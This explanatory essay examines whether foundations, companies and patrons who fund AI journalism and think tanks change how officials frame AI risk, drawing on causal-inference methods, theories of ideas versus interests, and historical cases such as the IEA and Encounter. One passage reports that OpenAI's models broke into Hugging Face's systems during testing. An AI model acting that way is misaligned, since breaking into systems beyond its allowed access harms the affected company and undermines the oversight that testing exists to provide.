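# Whether funding publications shapes how policymakers frame AI safety

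## What the question asks and why it is hard to answer

Foundations, companies and political groups fund some of the journalism and policy writing about artificial intelligence (AI), and some of them hope officials will adopt their view of the technology's risks. In October 2025, NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had received subpoenas in its legal fight with Elon Musk. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that the reporter's salary came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that places reporters in newsrooms, and that one of Tarbell's donors was among the groups in the story. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had a reason to read the story because his office was already investigating OpenAI in January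 2025, according to The Markup (2025).

Even if Bonta did read it, most of the question would remain open. That money changes what people write, that the writing reaches officials, that it changes what officials say, and that it changes what they decide are four separate claims. People on both sides of the argument about AI funding tend to treat them as one, and so take proof of a grant as proof of influence. The money also comes from more than one side. OpenAI renewed a $5 million commitment to local news in July 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), though newsrooms in that programme have used the support largely to build software tools.

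### Terms and frames

A subsidised publication is a magazine, newsletter, news post or report series for which a patron, rather than readers or advertisers, pays most of the costs. The funding for a single job can change from one kind to the other. Tarbell paid Kai Williams, a reporter at the newsletter Understanding AI, until the newsletter's publisher hired him. In Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*, the publisher told subscribers that their money now covered his salary. A think tank is an organisation outside government that produces policy research and advice for officials. AI safety means work and argument aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control.

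A frame is a way of describing an issue that defines what the problem is, who or what causes it, and which remedies fit. Agenda-setting is influence over which issues get attention. A group can have this influence without having much effect on how policymakers frame an issue. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million Twitter messages about AI from members of the public with messages about AI from the US Congress between 2017 and the start of 2021. He found that the public led lawmakers' attention to AI in general, which is agenda-setting, but influenced their framing only when it discussed AI's economic side. The public had no special role in drawing lawmakers to AI's ethics.

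Much of what American officials now say about AI risk fits one of three frames. The loss-of-control frame presents AI as a technology that may escape human direction, with catastrophe or extinction as the worst case. Senator Bernie Sanders used it in September 2026 when he said that the heads of AI companies admit "they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control" (Scripps News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). The competition frame presents AI mainly as an economic or military contest, usually with China. Representative Jim Himes used it when he said he wanted to ask the head of the chipmaker Nvidia "why NVIDIA's most advanced chips ended up in China" (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The present-harms frame describes AI through effects that people already feel,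 such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and job loss. Senator Josh Hawley used it in a 2025 letter to OpenAI, which said there is "increasing evidence that AI chatbots pose a grave harm to children" (letter covered in Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony*).

Other researchers categorize the frames differently. Schiff's prominent frames were economic, geopolitical and ethical, with no separate frame for loss of control, so a list that suited Congress in 2019 may miss what matters in 2026. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) distinguishes people who warn of extinction, "accelerationists" who want AI development unleashed, and critical scholars who point to present injustice. The accelerationist story overlaps with the competition frame when its supporters argue that regulation would make a country lose its geopolitical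 advantage, but it also promotes growth for its own sake. The paper draws on one manifesto-style text from each camp. It shows how the stories differ and how each could narrow the choice of policies, but it does not measure whether officials have adopted any of them.

Sorting real documents into frames is harder than the definitions suggest. *House Members Press Big AI CEOs on Election Protection Steps*, published by MeriTalk, reports that two House members wrote to seven AI companies in May 2026 about chatbots that give voters wrong information, which is a present harm. In the same letter, they called American leadership in AI a national security priority. A researcher who must give that letter a single label will leave out one of these frames, and two researchers may well choose different labels.

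### From money to a decision

The supposed influence runs along a chain: money, content, readership among officials and their staff, uptake, decision. Each link would leave different traces.

If funding changes content, a paid writer produces work that he or she would not otherwise have produced. That work may cover other topics, reach other conclusions, or only add more articles of the same kind. Williams's change of employer is close to the ideal comparison because the writer stays the same while the payer changes. If funding does not change content, his stories before and after the move should look alike, and he would have found a way to publish the earlier ones without Tarbell. But one writer is too few to settle the question, and habits he formed in one job may persist in the next.

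Readership is the hardest link to observe. Staff matter as much as officials, because an aide may read the article and draft the letter. The evidence consists of subscription lists, forwarded emails, citations and, occasionally, officials' own statements. Representative Greg Casar complained to OpenAI's chief executive about an outside investigation of the company by two nonprofits, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Redwood Research. He mentioned the investigators' six days of supervised access and their warning about possible errors, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Somebody in his office had evidently learned what was in the report. There are more explicit statements outside AI. Representative Deborah Ross said that without a small North Carolina newsroom's reporting on hospital care for rape victims "we would not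 have become as aware of the problem". Arnold Ventures' *As nonprofit newsrooms produce transformative journalism legislators take notice* quotes her, but Arnold Ventures funds that newsroom and had good reason to choose a striking example over weaker ones. A publication may have a large audience and still not reach anyone who drafts bills or briefs ministers.

Uptake occurs when a publication's frame, wording or proposal appears in what officials say or write. The strongest evidence is an explicit citation. Mother Jones reported that Hawley cited the METR and Redwood investigation when he opened a Senate inquiry into OpenAI in September 2026. The next best evidence is a distinctive phrase, number or remedy that appears in official texts only after publication. Uptake fails if officials read the work but keep talking as they did before, or if they were already using the same frame, wording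 or proposal.

A decision is a vote, a rule, a budget line or a formal inquiry. Policymakers' language can change a great deal without one. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards around it, but Congress has done little to follow up, Scripps News noted. Even when a decision follows a news story, the story may not have caused it. The Center for Investigative Reporting's *2025 fall impact report* (2025) describes how a congresswoman cited one of its reporter's stories, about cancelled federal grants for women workers, when she questioned the labor secretary in May 2025, and how the department reposted the grants in July. The story may have led to the reposting, but so may any other pressure on the department in those two months, and the account comes from the newsroom that published the story.

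The word "reliably" makes the question harder still. A single success shows that influence is possible, but judging reliability also requires counting the failures. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, calls impact the principal yardstick of its success and compiles examples in its annual reports. That is a sensible way to talk to donors, but the examples don't show how often its work has no effect. The chance of influence also falls quickly as the chain gets longer. If each of the four links held half the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold one time in sixteen. At 80% a link, it would still fail more often than not. A patron might still think the money well spent, since one changed law can be worth many ignored reports, but that would not make the influence reliable.

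### Selection, reverse causation and common causes

Showing that funded writers favour a frame, and that officials who use the frame read those writers, would not prove that the funding changed anything. Both facts could have several other explanations.

Selection occurs when a funder chooses writers who already hold its view, so the funding is associated with the view but doesn't cause it. Steering occurs when the funder changes what a writer says, whether through instructions, expectations or the writer's own caution. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. But selection can be unintentional, because people who apply to spend a year covering AI may worry about it more than other reporters do. The Examiner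 reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. It reported no comparison with unfunded reporters on the same beat, who also have to cover regulation. It also observed that negative headlines attract more readers, which applies to both groups. Funding like-minded writers can still have an effect, since a salary can put far more of their work into print, but we can learn little from the content alone about whether the money changed what they wrote.

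Causation may also run in reverse, with officials' interests creating the demand for the writing. A committee working on an AI bill needs briefing papers, and editors and donors notice that need. In early October 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was about to fund more coverage of AI. Senators had opened their inquiries into OpenAI some weeks earlier, so official attention preceded this money. Timing can help to separate the two directions, and Schiff relied on it. His main method, vector autoregression, predicts each series of messages from its own past and the past of the other series. The public leads if its earlier messages improve the forecast of lawmakers' later messages beyond what lawmakers' own past messages provide. The method establishes order in time, which rules out some explanations,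 but it cannot rule out a third factor that moved the public first and Congress a little later.

Such common causes are frequent in this subject. The most obvious is the focusing event, a sudden and visible occurrence that moves an issue up the agenda. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal testing. Hawley, who had written to OpenAI about children and chatbots a year earlier, now wrote about AI "going rogue". The nonprofits' report may have changed his language, but so may the break-in itself, or the estimates of three Anthropic researchers who had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. His letter mentions those researchers in a passage quoted in the Common Dreams article *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, from the other party, wrote to OpenAI the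 same week and pointed to the attack. Some letter would probably have gone out even without the report, though perhaps a vaguer one.

Elections can also change how much officials talk about AI. Democrats take control of both chambers, and of the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027, and Hendrix and Jackson list many technology inquiries that members plan to pursue. If a magazine about AI launched that month, officials would probably talk more about AI afterward even if no member of Congress read it.

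### A worked example

The usual remedy is a comparison group. In a hypothetical example, a funded magazine promotes the loss-of-control frame. Among officials who become readers, the frame appears in 10% of speeches about AI before the magazine launches and 30% a year later. The publisher claims credit for the 20-point rise. But among officials who never read the magazine, the frame also becomes more common, rising from 10% to 25%. Something other than the magazine caused that 15-point rise, and it presumably influenced the readers too.

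Difference-in-differences is the method of subtracting one change from the other:

(30 − 10) − (25 − 10) = 20 − 15 = 5

So the magazine can account for at most 5 of the 20 points, provided that its influence stayed among its readers. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as an accident in the news, and any fixed differences between them. If the readers had begun at 14%, because the magazine attracted people who already liked the frame, their rise would have been 16 points and the estimate 1 point, even though the final gap between the groups would be the same.

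The 5-point estimate assumes what statisticians call parallel trends, that is, that without the magazine, readers would have changed by as much as non-readers did. Equal starting points do not guarantee this. Officials who subscribe to a magazine about AI may be the ones whose interest was already growing, and if they would have reached 28% anyway, the true effect is 2 points. Researchers look for this problem by checking whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. The estimate can also be too low. If non-readers picked up the frame from colleagues who read the magazine, the magazine caused part of their 15-point increase too.

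Small samples are a further difficulty. With 200 speeches in each group in each period, the standard error of the estimate (how far chance alone would typically move it) is about 5.4 points, which is larger than the effect. Distinguishing a 5-point estimate from zero at the conventional 95% level would take nearly 900 speeches in each group in each period, and more in practice because speeches by the same senator resemble each other.

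Few data sets about officials offer a comparison this clean. The other kinds of evidence reach different parts of the chain.

| Kind of evidence | Link it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grant records | None alone; they establish who paid whom | A payment is not an effect |
| Comparisons of funded and unfunded writing | Money to content | Selection of writers |
| Randomised experiments | Reading to uptake, sometimes to decisions | Reading on request differs from ordinary reading |
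| Natural experiments, often using difference-in-differences | Readership, uptake or decisions | The groups may have been on different paths |
| Surveys and coded speeches | Whether officials' words changed | No cause without a comparison |
| Case histories and process tracing (looking for the evidence each step should have left) | Every link, in one case | Famous successes are over-represented |

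## Theories of whether ideas or interests govern policy

Anyone who funds a publication to change policy assumes that officials act at least partly on ideas. Economists and political scientists have long debated this assumption. Some argue that beliefs about how the world works eventually determine what governments do. Others argue that governments serve interests, meaning the money, votes or power people stand to gain or lose, and adopt ideas that suit those interests. If the second group is right, someone who funds a magazine about AI safety is either wasting money or paying for justifications of decisions that officials would have made anyway.

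### The case for ideas

The most famous statement of the case for ideas is by the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who ended *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), a technical book about unemployment, with a few paragraphs on whether anyone would act on it. He wrote that practical men who think themselves free of intellectual influence are "usually the slaves of some defunct economist", and that people vastly exaggerate the power of vested interests. He gave no cases or data, but he argued that few people in economics and politics take up new theories after the age of 25 or 30, so officials apply what they learned when they were young. He also thought that demand for new ideas mattered, and wrote that people in 1936 were "unusually expectant of a more fundamental diagnosis".

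If Keynes was right that ministers absorb no new theories after 30, a minister of 55 is working with ideas at least 25 years old. But junior aides draft some of what legislators sign, and an aide of 27 is still young enough to absorb new theories. So a magazine with young readers in government could affect policy within a few years.

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who disagreed with Keynes about most economic policy, gave a fuller account of how ideas spread. His 1949 essay *The Intellectuals and Socialism* focused on the people who pass on original thinkers' ideas, whom he called "secondhand dealers in ideas". They included journalists, teachers, radio commentators, novelists and cartoonists, as well as scientists and doctors talking outside their own fields. They need no special knowledge, and their influence comes from hearing new ideas before their audience does and choosing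 which ones to repeat. Hayek conceded that they had little power to get their opinions of the moment adopted, but claimed that they influenced politics over decades. Socialist ideals governed the thinking of active intellectuals in Germany by the end of the nineteenth century, and in England and France by about the First World War, many years before socialism became a determining influence on politics in those countries.

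Hayek thought that an idea's influence grew with its generality, and even with its vagueness, because intellectuals judge a proposal by whether it fits their picture of the world. If he was right, the loss-of-control and competition frames should spread more easily than a detailed plan for testing AI models.

The Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), a British think tank, has reprinted Hayek's essay, but parts of it should worry patrons. Hayek argued that employers can direct intellectuals only to a limited extent, because they hire them for knowledge the employers lack. He thought newspapers with capitalist owners had moved opinion towards socialism because their staff believed in it, and that the owners' attempts to impose orthodoxy may have made matters worse. If so, patrons get results by hiring people who already agree with them, and trying to steer staff may backfire. Hayek also warned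 that a free-market writer who accepts support from "men of affairs" will almost certainly lose credit with the intellectuals who might have spread his ideas. He added that a writer who wants officials to listen now must look practical and realistic, which discourages the bolder thinking that could change opinion later.

Milton Friedman, the American free-market economist, argued that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He wrote this in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, quoted in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023). He saw his own job as developing alternatives and keeping them available until a crisis came. On this view, a publication could have no visible effect for years and still matter a great deal later. Because the crisis need only be perceived, if writers can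 persuade officials that there is one, they also help create the conditions in which officials will want their proposals.

### The case for interests

Karl Marx thought material interests shape ideas, rather than the reverse. *The German Ideology*, which he and Friedrich Engels wrote in the 1840s, argues that the class that controls material production also controls the production of ideas, so the ruling ideas of any period are those of its ruling class. On this view, rich patrons will naturally own magazines, and the magazines will defend their owners' position but not create it. Hayek pointed out that left-wing parties had spread the belief that material interests decide politics while working hard to win over intellectuals.

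George Stigler, a Chicago economist, reached a similar conclusion from free-market premises. In *Economics or Ethics?* (1980), he asked why economists had criticised policies such as tariffs for two centuries with so little success. Economists usually answered that the public misunderstood trade. Stigler found this implausible, because anyone who calls a lasting policy a mistake has to explain why nobody corrects it. He argued that tariffs moved income to groups with political power, so they were "not mistaken for their supporters". Adam Smith had believed that merchants fooled the landowners who governed Britain. Stigler replied that these landowners were clever enough to hire the political writer Edmund Burke, and that Smith had probably misjudged the costs and benefits instead. He concluded that economists are popular to the extent that they "preach what the society wishes to hear".

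Stigler took a similar view of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain. Richard Cobden campaigned against them with famous eloquence, and Robert Peel, the prime minister, got Parliament to repeal them in 1846. According to the blog post *George Stigler on the Svengali influence of economists on public policy* (2014), Stigler held that the decline of the agricultural classes would have led England to repeal the laws even if Cobden had spoken only Yiddish, with a stammer, and Peel had been a narrow, stupid man.

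Stigler's claim is no easier to check than Keynes's about defunct economists, because nobody can rerun the 1840s without Cobden. Even if Stigler was right, the decline of farming may have determined the direction of policy but not the timing, and another ten years of expensive bread would have mattered to the people who bought it. Interests are also easy to find after the event. A theory that assumes somebody must be gaining from any policy that survives can explain any outcome.

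Stigler also qualified the argument in his own lecture, warning that a preacher's popularity does not necessarily measure his influence. He described the Fabians, a British socialist society that published many pamphlets, as "immensely more influential" supporters of equality than academic economists. His evidence is mostly about economists, so it does not rule out that other kinds of writers change policy.

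### Rodrik's attempt to combine them

In *When Ideas Trump Interests*, Rodrik (2014) accepted that organised interests are central to politics but denied that they determine policy by themselves. To act on an interest, people need beliefs about who they are and what they want, how the world works, and which actions are open to them. Writers can try to change any of these beliefs.

Rodrik, an economist, started from the standard model in which a ruling group chooses the actions that give it the most income. In simplified form:

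group's income = α × c

Here c is the size of the economy and α is the share that the group can take. Growth raises c, but it may strengthen the group's opponents and so lower α. In an invented example, the group takes 30% of an economy of 100, which gives it 30. Full liberalisation would raise the economy to 130 but cut the group's share to 20%, leaving it with 26, so the group blocks it. Then somebody proposes a partial reform that would raise the economy to 120 and leave the group a 28% share, worth 33.6, and the group adopts it. The group accepts reform because it has learned of another option, not because anyone's power or interests changed beforehand.

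In Rodrik's example from Chinese agriculture, the government began in the late 1970s to let farmers sell extra grain at market prices once they had delivered their planned quota at the official price. This gave farmers more reason to produce, while the state kept its revenue and city workers kept their cheap food.

The argument also explains why an interest group might pay for a publication. Rodrik observed that powerful groups in a democracy rarely win by openly arguing for their own advantage, so before the 2008 financial crisis, banks argued that deregulation would benefit ordinary people. A funded magazine can make this kind of case. An official persuaded by it is acting on an idea that an interest group paid to spread.

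Rodrik shows that interests alone can't predict policy when people are unsure what would serve them, but he is less convincing on how much ideas contribute. His main examples are successes he chose after the fact, and they left powerful groups better off, which Stigler would also have predicted. They also don't show that writers were the source of the ideas. Chinese planners got the grain scheme from existing black markets, and Rodrik suggested that practices in other places may be the most important source of policy ideas. A magazine can report on foreign practices, but officials can also learn about them from a visit or a colleague. Rodrik acknowledged that little research existed on when such innovations succeed, and asked why the Great Depression led to the New Deal in the United States but to fascism in parts of Europe.

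In a later paper, *The Political Economy of Ideas*, Sharun Mukand and Rodrik distinguish attempts to change people's beliefs about which policies work from attempts to change their sense of identity. This distinction is useful for AI, where a writer can argue that a safety rule would prevent accidents or that real patriots want to beat China. But the paper's framework is conceptual, so it cannot show how often either kind of argument overcomes an interest.

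### How ideas enter government

Political scientists have also studied the more practical matter of how information reaches officials and what they do with it.

Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use research, found in the 1970s that officials seldom applied a study's results directly to a decision. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) distinguishes this direct use from several others, including the use of research to support a position somebody already holds. Weiss thought the most common route was probably "enlightenment", in which concepts from many studies enter officials' thinking over the years, until they see a problem differently and can't say which study was responsible. She and Michael Bucuvalas interviewed 155 officials in American mental health agencies and asked them to rate summaries of real studies. The officials found research useful when it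 challenged existing policy as well as when it gave practical guidance. Weiss did not assume that enlightenment improved policy, because officials can absorb false generalisations as easily as true ones.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines when policymakers begin to seriously consider an idea. Kingdon, a political scientist, drew on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He described three "streams" that run largely separately: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists develop, and political events such as elections. When a pressing problem or a political change briefly opens a "policy window", people Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs" try to attach their proposals to a problem before the window closes.

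One of his cases was the health maintenance organisation, which provides medical care for a fixed payment in advance. In 1970 the Nixon administration wanted an answer to rising medical costs. Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota doctor, proposed prepaid group practice, which had existed for decades, under a new name. Congress passed a law to promote such organisations in 1973. Because the idea was old and costs had been rising for some time, the change in official demand explains the timing better than any new argument does.

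Kingdon's interviews suggest that journalism has limited influence on policy. The mass media came up as important in only about a quarter of them, compared with about two-thirds for academics, researchers and consultants, and more than four-fifths for interest groups. But he thought the press helped specialists in different parts of government learn what others were doing, which suggests a role for a small magazine that those specialists read, and perhaps a larger role for a think-tank report.

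Peter Hall, in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), sorted policy changes by depth. A first-order change adjusts an existing instrument, as when a government raises an interest rate. A second-order change brings in a new instrument for the same goals, such as the cash limits that British governments placed on public spending in the 1970s. A third-order change replaces the goals and the beliefs behind them. Hall's example was Britain's move between 1970 and 1989 from Keynesian policy, which prioritized employment, to monetarism, which prioritized controlling inflation.

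Officials and their expert advisers made the smaller changes largely on their own. Before the third-order change, inflation and unemployment had risen together, and the Treasury's experts could no longer explain events convincingly. The argument therefore spread to politicians, the financial press and think tanks, and outside writers mattered more once the experts had lost authority. Monetarism became the government's general approach only after the Conservatives won the 1979 election, so Hall's case includes a change in power as well as a change in ideas.

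### What each theory predicts for a subsidised publication

None of these authors was writing about AI magazines, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Theory | Size and delay of the effect | Where it should be strongest | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | Large, but 25 years or more through ministers; sooner through young staff | Theories that people meet before the age of 30 | Officials who read the work when young decide just as their peers do |
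| Hayek | Large but diffuse, over a generation | Broad ideas that fit intellectuals' existing outlook | Officials adopt a frame before journalists and teachers do |
| Friedman and Kingdon | Little until a crisis or other window, then possibly large within months | Problems for which somebody has a proposal ready | Officials in a crisis use prepared proposals no more than improvised ones |
| Marx and Stigler | Close to zero on decisions; fast uptake of convenient arguments | Issues on which no strong interest has a position | Readers defy organised interests more often than similar non-readers |
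| Rodrik | Anything from none to large; fast if the idea suits those in power | Issues on which people don't know which policy serves them | New options make no difference while power stays the same |
| Weiss | Small for any one publication, over several years | Concepts that many sources repeat | Officials keep the same concepts despite years of exposure |
| Hall | Small in routine policy; large in rare shifts that take a decade or more | Failures that official experts cannot explain | Goals change with no prior failure and no outside debate |

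Several of these theories suggest that a publication is most likely to influence officials on issues that are unfamiliar, technical and not yet partisan. An official who has read little about an issue has less to weigh against a new argument. If his opinion were an average of everything he had read, one article would count for a fifth of it when he had read four others, and for 1% when he had read 99 others. On a technical issue, officials must rely on others to interpret the evidence, which gives power to the people Hayek described. And before an issue becomes partisan, an official can change position without breaking with his party.

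Technical issues can also favour interests over ideas, because companies follow obscure rules closely when their profits are at stake, while voters hardly notice them. So technical difficulty helps a publication mainly where companies disagree or have not yet worked out what they want. On AI, senators from both parties were pressing OpenAI in September 2026, so party loyalty alone did not determine senators' positions. But AI companies had a great deal to lose from binding rules. A publication should therefore be more likely to change how officials describe AI's dangers than to bring about a law that costs those companies money.

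Short studies cannot test all of these theories equally well. If officials who read a magazine behave no differently after two years, that is evidence against claims of quick results, but only weak evidence against Keynes, Hayek or Hall, who expected ideas to take much longer to affect policy. A donor who wants results within a three-year grant needs something like Kingdon's policy window to open in that time, which the donor usually can't arrange.

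### Making the claims testable

Keynes wrote that ideas prevail "soon or late", and Hayek that it was "merely a question of time" before intellectuals' views governed politics. Neither gave a date after which he would have admitted to being wrong. Hayek's theory would have looked correct if the United States had become socialist, and when it did not, his followers could say that free-market intellectuals had won the argument in time. Keynes's version has the further problem that there have been so many past economists that almost any policy resembles something one of them wrote. The resemblance does not show that anyone in government got the idea from that economist.

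Some arithmetic shows how much difference a deadline makes. Suppose that a magazine publishes 20 proposals and has no influence at all, and that each proposal has a 5% chance each year of becoming policy for other reasons. The chance that a given proposal becomes policy within 20 years is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

About 13 of the 20 proposals would succeed, and the publisher could show donors an impressive list. The chance of a proposal succeeding within two years is just under 10%, so only about two would succeed by then. Setting a deadline removes much of the false credit, though the magazine would not have caused even those two successes. A fair test also needs a comparison with similar proposals that the magazine did not publish.

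To test Keynes's claim, one would need to specify the idea, the readers, the decision and the date. For example, one could predict that legislative aides who read a particular magazine before they turned 30 will, within ten years, be more likely to draft bills requiring safety tests than aides of the same age and party who never saw it. If the two groups draft such bills at the same rate, that prediction is wrong. One could test Hayek's claim by measuring whether journalists take up a frame before officials do, using the kind of timing analysis that Schiff applied to lawmakers and the public. If officials regularly use the frame first, journalists are following the government on that issue.

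The claim that interests govern policy should also be tested against predictions made in advance. Before a vote, a researcher would record what the affected companies, agencies and voters wanted, and use those positions to predict how each legislator would vote. If legislators who read the magazine departed from the predictions no more often than non-readers, the result would be consistent with Stigler's view. It would count against his view if readers departed from the predictions more often than non-readers with the same party, donors and kind of constituency, and always towards the magazine's position, provided the offices that received the magazine were chosen at random.

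## Case histories of subsidised magazines and think tanks

People who think patrons can change policy by funding publications repeatedly cite five successes: the Institute of Economic Affairs in Margaret Thatcher's Britain, the magazine Encounter, the quarterly The Public Interest, the Heritage Foundation's Mandate for Leadership, and the research behind the 1991 American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. Most of these histories cover decades, which is long enough for the slow effects that Keynes and Hayek expected. But much of the testimony comes from people who wrote the work or paid for it.

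### The Institute of Economic Affairs and Thatcher

Antony Fisher, a British businessman, founded the Institute of Economic Affairs in 1955 after Hayek advised him to supply intellectuals with arguments for free markets. Business donors paid most of its costs. Ralph Harris and Arthur Seldon, who ran it, published short pamphlets by economists on subjects from housing to health care. In 1970 they published a lecture by Milton Friedman on controlling inflation through the money supply. The Times, the Daily Telegraph and the Sunday Telegraph helped spread these arguments, so politicians could learn them without reading the pamphlets.

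DeSmog's *How the Neoliberal Dream Became the Reality of Thatcherism* (2014) quotes Thatcher recalling regular lunches at the institute in the 1970s with people who "had been right when we in government had gone wrong". One of them, the economist Alan Walters, became her adviser in 1981. She also said she had learned a great deal from Keith Joseph, the Conservative politician who made her vice chairman of a second think tank, the Centre for Policy Studies, in 1974.

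The strongest rival explanation is that Thatcher already agreed with the institute when it reached her. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Lady Thatcher and the IEA* dates her reading of classical liberal books, and her interest in monetary theory and union reform, to before 1960. The institute's staff noticed her only in the late 1960s. When Seldon asked Geoffrey Howe, later her chancellor, whether they could hope for better things from her, Howe replied, "I'm not at all sure about Margaret." This account is more believable because the institute would gain more by claiming her as a pupil.

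Events also pushed the Conservatives towards new ideas. They lost two elections in 1974, and inflation passed 20% the next year. The Independent's *Unthinkable thoughts make history*, a review of Richard Cockett's history of the free-market think tanks, describes a party meeting where those present concluded that the policies of Edward Heath's government had been right but that ministers had not persisted with them. Cockett thought this meeting made Joseph decide to found the second think tank. So Joseph broke with the old policies in good part because they had failed, although the institute had an alternative ready.

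The best evidence against the institute's influence is that a Labour government also adopted money-supply targets and cut spending in 1976, while it negotiated a loan from the International Monetary Fund. This suggests that any British government might have moved the same way. But Labour's shift may partly reflect the influence of the wider network to which the institute belonged. The Labour prime minister, James Callaghan, told his party that year that governments could no longer spend their way out of a recession. His son-in-law, the economic journalist Peter Jay, wrote that part of the speech, and Jay had taken up ideas from economists in Hayek's circle.

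Ledger, in *Neo-liberal Thought and Thatcherism*, found the link between the institute and government policy clearest in economic policy and deregulation. If ideology alone had governed policy, the government would have followed the institute about equally in every field. Whisker (2020), in *Explaining departures from New Right ideology in Conservative Party policy-making*, used party and government archives to weigh ideology against electoral and institutional pressures in economic management, health care and defence. He pointed out that the most influential accounts of Thatcherism were written before those archives began to open.

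School vouchers show how much those other pressures mattered. The institute had promoted vouchers, which would let parents spend public money at the school of their choice, since the 1960s. Joseph became education secretary in 1981 and examined the idea sympathetically, but he dropped it in 1983, even though the institute had a proposal ready and the government had a large majority. Seldon later wrote a book about why the idea had failed.

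### Encounter and the Congress for Cultural Freedom

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began paying for Encounter, a London monthly, in 1953 with the more limited aim of strengthening what it called the non-communist left against communism and neutralism. The money passed through the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an apparently independent organisation that ran conferences and magazines. New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (1999) describes a dummy foundation that sent dollars to Encounter's London account, and smaller British sums that arrived in brown envelopes or as cheques from the film director Alexander Korda and the millionaire Victor Rothschild. Thomas Braden, the CIA officer in charge, later said the agency spent about $900,000 a year on the whole Congress, according to Spartacus Educational's *Congress for Cultural Freedom*. Encounter received only part of that.

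The magazine published poetry and criticism alongside political essays, and politicians on the right of the Labour Party read it. Anthony Crosland, who became foreign secretary in 1976, wrote for it. He and Hugh Gaitskell, the party's leader from 1955, also attended the Congress's conferences. When Labour's 1960 conference voted for Britain to give up nuclear weapons unilaterally, Gaitskell fought the decision and reversed it a year later, which was the kind of result the CIA wanted. But Gaitskell had already served in the Labour government that helped to found NATO in 1949, four years before the magazine's first issue. The magazine gave these politicians a place to publish and meet, but there is little sign that it changed their views.

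Historians disagree about what the CIA achieved by funding the Congress for Cultural Freedom. Peter Coleman argued that the Congress succeeded in undermining Soviet totalitarianism, according to Wikipedia's article on the organisation. Coleman had edited the Congress's Australian magazine, so he was not a detached judge. Frances Stonor Saunders argued in *The Cultural Cold War* that the secret funding damaged intellectual freedom. In a passage quoted by Declassified UK, she wrote that the editors could publish whatever they liked "as long as this did not adversely affect American interests".

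The CIA's review of Saunders's *The Cultural Cold War* objects that she names nobody whose intellectual growth suffered, and nobody who changed sides when the funding was revealed. The reviewer had an obvious interest in the answer, but the point is reasonable. It also counts against Coleman, because nobody has named neutral politicians whom the magazine turned into anti-communists.

Other historians have found that the money had unpredictable effects. The historian Patrick Iber, in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Campaigning Culture and the Global Cold War*, cites Hugh Wilford's argument that the CIA did not always get what it wanted, even when it tried to dictate. Iber's own research on Latin America found that the Congress for Cultural Freedom had helped Fidel Castro come to power. In *Literati dine out on the cultural cold war*, Wilford (2003) called the results in Britain mixed but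 thought they had prepared the way for Tony Blair. Gaitskell had failed in 1959 and 1960 to remove Labour's constitutional commitment to public ownership. Blair succeeded in 1995, after four consecutive election defeats, and those defeats explain the change at least as well as essays from the 1950s do.

Reporters exposed the CIA's role in funding Encounter in 1967. Stephen Spender, one of the editors, resigned, as did the critic Frank Kermode, while Melvin Lasky stayed on. The CIA had already stopped paying by then. Prospect's *Cultural capital* (2022) dates the secret funding to Encounter's first decade or so. The magazine survived without CIA money until 1991, but most people now remember it for the source of its early funding.

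### The Public Interest

Irving Kristol, the first American co-editor of Encounter, returned to New York and founded the quarterly The Public Interest with the sociologist Daniel Bell in 1965. The financier Warren Manshel put up about $10,000 to start it, and conservative foundations later gave it grants. Its circulation was only about 10,000 even in good years. It published social scientists who asked whether government programmes on poverty, schools and crime did what their designers promised.

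Some of the journal's readers were already in government or about to join it. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who wrote for the first issue, became President Richard Nixon's adviser on urban affairs in 1969 and later a senator. His appointment connected the journal directly to the White House, but he had already served two presidents, and we can't tell whether the journal influenced Nixon's decision to hire him.

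The strongest evidence that The Public Interest influenced legislation concerns taxes. In 1975 the magazine published an essay by Jude Wanniski, an editorial writer at The Wall Street Journal, on the economists Robert Mundell and Arthur Laffer, who argued that lower tax rates would produce faster growth. In 1978 it published a second essay by Wanniski, which popularised the "Laffer curve". The curve shows how cutting a high tax rate could maintain or even raise revenue if people earn enough more in response. If the government cuts a 50% rate to 40% when taxable income is 100, income must grow to 125 to keep revenue at 50. Most economists doubted that American rates were high enough for a tax cut to pay for itself.

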